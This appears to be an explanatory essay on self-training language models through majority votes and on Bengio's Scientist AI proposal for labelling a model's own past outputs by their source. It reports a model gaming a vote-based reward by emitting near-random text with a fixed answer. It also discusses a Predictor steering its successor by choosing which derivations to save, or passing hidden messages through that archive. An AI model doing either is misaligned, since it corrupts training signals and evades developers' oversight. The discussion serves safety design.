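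Repeating the procedure reduces the error further. Suppose δ is small enough compared with σ, enough answers pass the check, and the first model is reasonably accurate. Then each round multiplies the remaining old error by at most 2(δ/σ)⁴/9, until only a random error of order dδσ/m is left. With a loose check, the error takes many more rounds to shrink.

Sheen and Zhou also tested the method on human ratings of how similar two sentences are. Error was lowest when strictness and the amount of noise were both intermediate. The ratings are themselves noisy, which may be part of the reason.

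These results depend on a verifier that measures distance from the truth. If it had measured distance from the model's own prediction, the accepted answers would have averaged 0.8 again, however many times the process was repeated. A language model that judges its own solutions lies between these two cases. It can correct a mistake only to the extent that it doesn't make the same mistake when judging.

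### Rewarding agreement

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A majority vote requires neither known answers nor a judge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem and earned a reward for every solution that ended in the most common answer, which restates what the model already believed.

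This worked surprisingly well at first. With two of the three collections of training problems, the model's best scores on new tests matched those of a copy rewarded for correct answers. With all three, its best scores were about twice those of the original model.

On DAPO, the hardest collection, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. Agreement among the model's answers jumped at the same time, because it had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximized the reward, which was based on how well its answers agreed. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier collections led to a similar collapse.

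Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, and a small set of problems with known answers was enough to decide when to stop. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse considerably. They also took the votes once, from the original model, and kept them fixed. The model could then no longer increase its reward by changing the vote, and training remained stable at a similar accuracy.

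Training on the majority answer is riskier for difficult problems because the most common answer is more often wrong. Suppose 14 of 32 solutions give the same wrong answer, 10 give the right one and 8 give various others. Training rewards the 14, so the wrong answer becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that newer methods ignore uncertain majorities or step in when the right answer starts to disappear from the votes. These safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

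### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why such training works despite so many wrong votes. Training adds up the weight adjustments from a whole batch of problems, and one problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

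Let B be the number of problems in a batch and ε the share with a wrong vote. Let s_e be the typical size of the errors that wrong votes cause, and s_g the typical size of the adjustments that true answers would cause. Finally, let ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far the errors, and the correct adjustments, point the same way (0 means not at all). The size R of the combined error, relative to the correct adjustment for the whole batch, is given by

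R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here "error" means only the part that turns the adjustment in a wrong direction, since a part that only shrinks it does less harm. Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured in one model.

| Problems per batch | R if the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | R if they are as aligned as the correct adjustments (ρ_e = 0.02) |
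|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors fade as the batch grows, even with this many wrong votes, but aligned errors do not.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing how different rewards for the same solutions would change the model's weights. Their measure is 1 if two rewards push the weights in the same direction on average, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. When they reversed a random 20% of the correct rewards, the measure stayed at about 1. When they instead reversed 20% by a rule that favoured short solutions on every problem, it fell to 0.29, and reversing 31% by that rule lowered it to −0.13. Majority votes gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of solutions, but the measure was still 0.997 because the errors differed from problem to problem.

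The same calculation suggests that voting will not remove errors caused by widespread misconceptions. These errors recur on many questions and push the weights in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when a model returns to the same problems until its errors on them add up.

Wilson and colleagues' training runs on Qwen3-4B-Base lasted 20 steps with 256 problems each, or 5,120 problems. The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw began after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The models and problems were different, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the newer runs may have ended too early to show a collapse. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined closely, the errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

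The two studies reached different conclusions about fixed votes. Shafayat and colleagues found them safer than fresh votes and about as good. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model produced far less of the correct adjustment than fresh ones. But the studies measured different things, and a weaker adjustment can still lead to a good model if training continues long enough and stays stable.

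### More accurate or only more confident

A model can learn to give the same answer to a problem more often without becoming much more accurate. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, Wilson and colleagues measured how often a single answer was right and how often the most common of 64 answers was right.

| Reward during training | Gain in accuracy of a single answer | Gain in accuracy of the most common of 64 answers |
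|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

On single answers, vote training did nearly as well as training on true answers. But most of its gain came from giving, in one attempt, an answer that the original model would already have reached by voting. This helps a user who can make only one attempt, and it is another case of training that stores the result of a large computation. It adds little to what the model can work out when given more time.

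Training a language model on its own reasoning improved its answers to some hard problems. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would be expected by chance from sampling the answers again. The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have improved by learning from other problems.

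During vote training, agreement rose faster than accuracy. The gap between the share of solutions that matched the vote and the share that were right grew from 9 to 15 points, but stayed at 9 or 10 during training on true answers. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on 2024 AIME problems. The model's agreement with itself rose much faster when the reward was based on votes than when it was based on true answers. With votes, agreement soon reached its limit, after which accuracy stopped improving.

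Training a model to repeat its own most common answers can make it worse in a way that test scores don't show, if people read its agreement with itself as confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and gives its most common answer 70% of the time. That answer is right on 60 of the questions, so a single answer is right 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. If training raises the frequency of the most common answer to 99%, accuracy rises to about 60%. But the model then gives the right answer a probability of only 1% on the other 40 questions, and its average log loss rises from 1.0 to about 2.7 bits.

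Training a model to judge its own solutions comes closer to training its confidence. But Chen and colleagues rewarded the model only for its verdict of right or wrong, and they used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A model trained this way could learn to expect half its solutions to be wrong, whatever the real share is.

### Why test scores do not show how a model weighs evidence

In mathematics, a model can hardly be too confident in a right answer, because the target posterior is already 0 or 1. For questions about the world, the target can lie in between. In the village well example, the probability of contamination after one positive test is 80%. A model that answers "contaminated" in 80% of its attempts and "clean" in the rest expresses this probability correctly. Over many such wells, a single answer is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

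If developers reward the model for giving its own most common answer, it learns to answer "contaminated" every time. Its score on a test that counts right answers rises from 68% to 80%, although it has learned nothing about wells, and its answers now suggest more certainty than the data support. Rewarding it for identifying the true state of each well would have the same effect if the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, because always choosing the more probable answer gets the most reward.

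Such a test also misses double counting. A model that reads its own earlier "80%" and moves to 94% still gives the same answer, so it gets the same score. The mistake would show only if the model then received contrary evidence. After one negative result from an independent kit, the correct odds return to even, but a model that had counted its own answer as a second positive test would still be at 4 to 1.

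The self-training experiments did not test whether a model weighs its own past text correctly. Their problems included all the information needed to solve them, and the researchers scored final answers. A test would need to compare the probabilities the model gives with and without that text, on questions where it is known how much the probabilities should change.

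## How a world model can label and use its own past outputs

An ordinary language model learns to imitate its training text, whether that text is a laboratory measurement, a rumour or one of the model's own old answers. In the design for Scientist AI, developers would label these kinds of text differently before training starts, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the system as work in progress at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded.

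### Claims and facts

Every record becomes either a communication act or a factual observation. A communication act records that a named source made a statement at a particular place and date. A factual observation records a measurement, the output of an executed computation, or a proven statement. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, which stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The claim is false, but a Bayesian reasoner can safely condition on the fact that the society made it.

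Most text counts as a communication act by default. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) puts even the claims in scientific papers in this category, along with tweets. Factual observations are therefore scarce, and subjects such as history or psychology may have almost none.

To learn about the world from claims, the Predictor needs hidden variables, which are statements whose truth the data do not directly give. Whenever a source claims x, training must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. A companion network, the Explainer, can generate others, such as a motive for lying, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that the network must therefore assign a probability to the claim itself, even on subjects where its training data contain only claims. A user can then ask whether a well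 is contaminated, not just what a web page would say about it.

Suppose a laboratory and a seller of bottled water each claim that a village well is contaminated. The laboratory would say this of 80% of contaminated wells and 20% of clean ones, so its claim has a Bayes factor of 4. The seller would say it of 90% of contaminated wells and 75% of clean ones, which gives a factor of only 1.2. Starting from even odds, the laboratory's claim raises the probability of contamination to 80%, and the seller's raises it to about 55%. The two claims have the same wording, so a model can weigh them differently only if it knows the source of each.

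### The Predictor as a source

The observed effects of a Predictor's answers may enter a later dataset as ordinary records, but Bengio and colleagues do not say how to label the answers themselves. Their definitions imply that a past answer is a communication act whose source is a Predictor, and that only the parts somebody has measured, computed or proved can become factual observations.

The table applies this inference to four kinds of text. It assumes that the new dataset contains all the data behind the old text.

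| Old text | Label | Provenance needed | Change in P_n | Change in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated probability | Communication act | Model version, its dataset, the computation behind the figure | None about the claim | Large if Q could not do the computation, otherwise none |
| Unchecked proof | Communication act | Number of attempts, rule for choosing among them, the author's error rate | None about the theorem | Upward, by an amount that depends on the provenance |
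| Checked proof | Factual observation for the formal statement, communication act for the written argument | Formal statement, definitions, version of the checker | None about the theorem | To nearly 1 for the formal statement |
| Analysis of old data | Factual observation for the program's output, communication act for the conclusion | Input records, code, assumptions, other analyses tried | None about the conclusion | Towards what the data imply |

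### A restated probability

Suppose version 3 of a Predictor answered that a village well is contaminated with probability 80%. The record should keep the whole event, including the date and the dataset D_m on which version 3 was trained. Since the new dataset D_n includes D_m, the old answer doesn't change the probability of contamination under P_n. It can change the probabilities of other claims, such as those about why the villagers stopped using the well a week later.

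It helps to give Q a second hidden variable alongside "the well is contaminated". Bengio and colleagues allow this variable to be a statement about the target posterior itself, such as "given D_m, the probability of contamination is about 80%". The prior and D_m determine whether that statement is true, even though nobody knows whether the well is contaminated.

If the old answer came from the compute-intensive groundwater simulation described earlier, it is evidence for this second statement. That is how Q's answer about the well can rise from 50% to 74%, while copies and reruns can never raise it above 80%.

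### An unchecked proof

Proven statements count as factual observations, but Bengio and colleagues do not specify who must check the proof. Their cautious default suggests that a proof approved only by its author counts as a communication act. The conclusion already has probability 0 or 1 under P_n, but Q's estimate depends on an assessment of the proof's text.

Q can evaluate the proof line by line, since each line makes a claim and so has its own hidden variable. Lucas's test of 2^67 − 1 takes 65 rounds. If Q assigns each round a 99% probability of being right and the errors are independent, the probability that all 65 are right is 0.99^65, or about 52%. For the whole calculation to reach 99%, each round would need a probability of about 99.985%.

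Q can also use the author's past reliability, as in the earlier example where a convincing derivation raised a claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.86. This requires information about how many attempts the author made and how the one to keep was chosen.

### A checked proof

If Lean accepts a formal proof, Q for the formal statement should move to nearly 1. The written argument and its English summary remain communication acts, because Lean did not check them. Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 need no provenance, because the labelling program can check them by multiplying.

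A false statement does much more damage when labelled as a factual observation than as a claim. Calculating the target posterior requires dividing by the prior probability of the dataset. A prior that respects logic gives a false theorem probability zero, so a dataset that contains one as a fact also has probability zero, and the calculation becomes 0/0. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that any answer then satisfies the training objective. They are mainly concerned with self-contradictory questions, but the same division applies to a dataset.

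It is safer to record that a particular version of Lean accepted a particular file. That record describes the output of an executed computation, and it stays true even if Lean's kernel has a bug like the one that let through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Q can still treat the theorem as almost certain, and developers don't have to delete a "fact" if somebody later finds a bug.

### An analysis of old data

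Suppose an earlier model ran a program on four nitrate measurements, got 0.80, and concluded that a well's nitrate level is 0.80 milligrams per litre above the district average. The program's output is a factual observation if the record identifies the program and the four inputs. The conclusion is a communication act. The assumption that the measurement errors are independent is a hidden variable, and the later model must assign its own probability to it.

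The record identifies the inputs, so a Q that had processed only the first measurement can move from 1.00 to 0.80 without counting that measurement twice.

"Output of an executed computation" covers more than arithmetic, because a program can also read a sensor, search a database or call a language model. Suppose a script queries version 3 about the well and prints "80%". Someone applying the definition mechanically could label this a factual observation about the well, even though it only restates the model's belief and nobody tested the water.

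The factual label should therefore cover only the statement that this program printed this output from these inputs. For a multiplication, the inputs are in the record and the result follows from them with certainty. Inputs from the world or from another model need their own labels.

Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization will sometimes make mistakes. They recommend adding checks that flag suspicious records and having the Predictor express more uncertainty or decline to answer where such mistakes could be dangerous.

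### Copies in the training loss

Even correct labels do not prevent a model from counting copies as separate evidence. In ordinary training, developers minimise a loss, and every record adds a term to it. Suppose k web pages state that a well is contaminated and m pages state that it is clean. If q is the probability that a model gives to "contaminated", the loss is

−k log q − m log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = k/(k + m). With one page on each side, the model learns 50%. If eight more sites copy the first page, it learns 90%. This is a good forecast of what the next web page will say, but nobody has learned anything new about the well.

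Fornasiere and colleagues use a similar example, in which somebody floods the internet with "the Earth is flat". Each copy makes an ordinary model more likely to repeat the sentence. They argue that a model trained on a contextualized dataset would learn from the copies about the people who make the claim, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape. Bengio makes the same point to 80,000 Hours, arguing that a group with a shared false belief explains the copies better than a flat Earth does.

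That works if the model finds the better explanation. For the shape of the Earth, a vast amount of other data points to it. For a village well with a single test result, there may be no other data. The model could then count nine pages as nine separate tests when eight of them are copies of the first. The label "this site claimed that the well is contaminated" is the same whether a site reports its own test or copies another site, so the model also needs information about which sites copied which.

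In the exact theory, recording a fact twice does no harm, because conditioning on it again changes nothing. Bengio and colleagues also require a training objective that only P_n minimises, and they weight it by question instead of by record. But a network of limited size cannot match P_n everywhere, so the weights still matter. Suppose a network must give the same answer for two wells, although the targets are 0.8 and 0.2. If both wells come up equally often in training, the squared error is lowest at 0.5. If copied pages make the first well come up nine times as often, the error is lowest at 0.74.

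### When the provenance is gone

Losing the record of where a text came from affects the target posterior as well as the Predictor. Even an ideal reasoner, which knows everything that follows from its data, may be unable to tell who wrote an anonymous web page.

The anonymous page might report a second test kit's result or repeat an earlier model's output. Without knowing which, P_n for contamination was 86%. It would be 94% if the page were known to report a second kit's result, and 80% if it were known to repeat the earlier model. More computing power cannot make up for the missing provenance, because the uncertainty about the page's source is empirical.

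Developers can prevent some of this loss by keeping a private log of every answer their models give, along with the model version and dataset, and checking new web text against it. This catches exact copies, but rewritten text is harder to match. The reworded health papers, for example, got past a plagiarism detector. The log also doesn't cover other companies' models.

People may also plant false records. When a listener raised this after his talk, Bengio answered that developers should use the factual label only where they know something is true. Otherwise, they should record that a statement appeared on a certain website on a certain date. A planted page is then evidence only that somebody published it. Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not rule out attacks that target the labelling program or distort the training data as a whole.

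### Exclude, certify, rerun or merge

Developers could handle a model's old text more simply than by labelling all of it.

| Policy | What the later model loses | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude all self-written text | Every saved computation, and the explanation for the text's effects | Old text that nobody recognises |
| Keep only certificates | Results that have no short check | Very few about the certified claims |
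| Rerun computations | Nothing, but the developers pay for them again | Wrong inputs and assumptions |
| Merge duplicates | Independent results that look alike | Rewritten copies, and errors in the text that remains |

Excluding a model's past outputs can create a new form of double counting, even though it looks like the safest choice. Suppose villagers normally stop using 60% of contaminated wells and 15% of clean ones. A later model that has the positive test result puts the probability of contamination at 80%, then raises it to 94% when it learns that the villagers have abandoned the well. But if they abandoned it because of version 3's answer, which relied on the same test, the probability should stay at 80%. If the developers deleted that answer, they would also remove the explanation for the villagers' behaviour.

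Developers can leave text out of the dataset D_n and still train on it. In the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, one part of the system writes theories about the world and generates synthetic examples from them. A second part, which answers questions, learns from these examples. They compare this to how AlphaGo learned from games generated from the rules of Go.

Such examples supply computation but are not counted as observations of the world. They are only as good as the theories behind them, and according to the 2025 paper, training on simulations from an overconfident world model can amplify even rare errors.

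Keeping only results with certificates avoids most questions of trust, but few useful results have one. The 80% from the groundwater simulation, unlike the factors of a number, has no certificate, so a later model would have to do without that figure or run the simulation again.

Rerunning every saved computation may take too much compute, so developers could rerun a random sample. If 2% of 10,000 saved computations are faulty, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one faulty computation. If all 100 come out right, developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the collection are faulty, and later models can use that limit to judge how reliable the rest are.

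Developers should merge duplicates by origin, not wording. Two laboratories may publish identical sentences about separate positive tests, and merging these would reduce the odds from 16:1 to 4:1. A merged record can still list every site that carried the text, which helps answer questions about who has read it.

These policies work better together. Developers could keep old answers as communication acts, merge those with the same origin, and give the factual label only to certificates and computations they have rerun. Excluding text entirely makes sense mainly when nobody can establish its origin or check anything in it.

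### Choosing what a successor reads

If version 3 writes thousands of derivations and also chooses which ones to save for version 4, could it steer version 4 by doing so?

Correct derivations from data that version 4 already has cannot change its target posterior, but reading only some of them can change Q. In the leaking pipe example, all ten considerations together implied a 20% probability of a leak, while the four in favour alone implied 94%. If version 4 starts at 50% and reads only those four, it ends up further from the target than if it had read nothing, even if all four records are true and correctly labelled.

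Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The ban covers the training objective, network updates, and the choice of which saved version to use. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the only permitted reward as the explanatory power of the system's hypotheses. Training that follows this rule gives version 3 no reason to favour derivations for their effect on what version 4 does. Version 3 could still make a biased selection by accident, or because somebody instructed it to.

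The ban does not mention choosing text for a later dataset. Another of their requirements probably covers it, because every selection made outside the Predictor must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. They also say that success for a component that learns which tools to use should mean a better fit to the training target, not an effect on the world.

Developers could apply the same standard to derivations by scoring each one on how much it improves a model's answers on a fixed dataset. Scoring derivations by version 4's accuracy about future events would be riskier because, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, a system that maximises its long-term accuracy may do well by making the world more predictable.

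An archive of derivations is also a kind of memory, and the Predictor is supposed to have no memory between questions. The 2025 paper describes feeding the Predictor's outputs back into later questions as a way to turn it into an agent. An archive also carries information from one version to the next, though more slowly. Developers can prevent the model from choosing what gets saved by saving every attempt, or a random tenth of them, along with the number of failures. Short certificates also leave less room for hidden messages than long arguments do.

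Bengio and colleagues write that their training avoids any loop in which a model's released outputs generate training updates. This is true within one training run, but once old answers enter the next run's dataset, they influence its updates. The paper's safety theorem covers a single Predictor with a fixed dataset, and the analysis leaves out attacks through the choice of data. The paper therefore does not establish that a series of Predictors that learn from each other's text would be safe.

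### What the design leaves open

Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Someone still has to write a program that decides whether a statement counts as proven, whether two pages have the same origin, and whether a number came from an instrument or a model.

The design also lacks a way to measure how far Q may be from P_n because of limited computing power. The 2025 paper calls this "computational uncertainty". Like logical uncertainty, it shrinks with more computation, and a single probability cannot express it. In each of these cases, Q might answer 50%:

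| Question | What Q should expect P_n to be |
|---|---|
| Did an unseen fair coin land heads? | 50% |
| Is the well contaminated, before anyone runs the simulation? | 80% or 20%, with equal probability |
| Is a certain large number prime, if half of similar numbers are? | 0% or 100%, with equal probability |

A derivation from the existing data can improve the last two answers but not the first. Developers who could measure these differences would know which derivations are worth saving.

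Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would estimate how much to trust its own answers by giving a confidence interval around each probability. The 2026 paper leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work. For now, developers could test a Predictor on small artificial problems, such as a district of 100 wells, where they can calculate P_n exactly and see how far an old derivation moves Q towards P_n.
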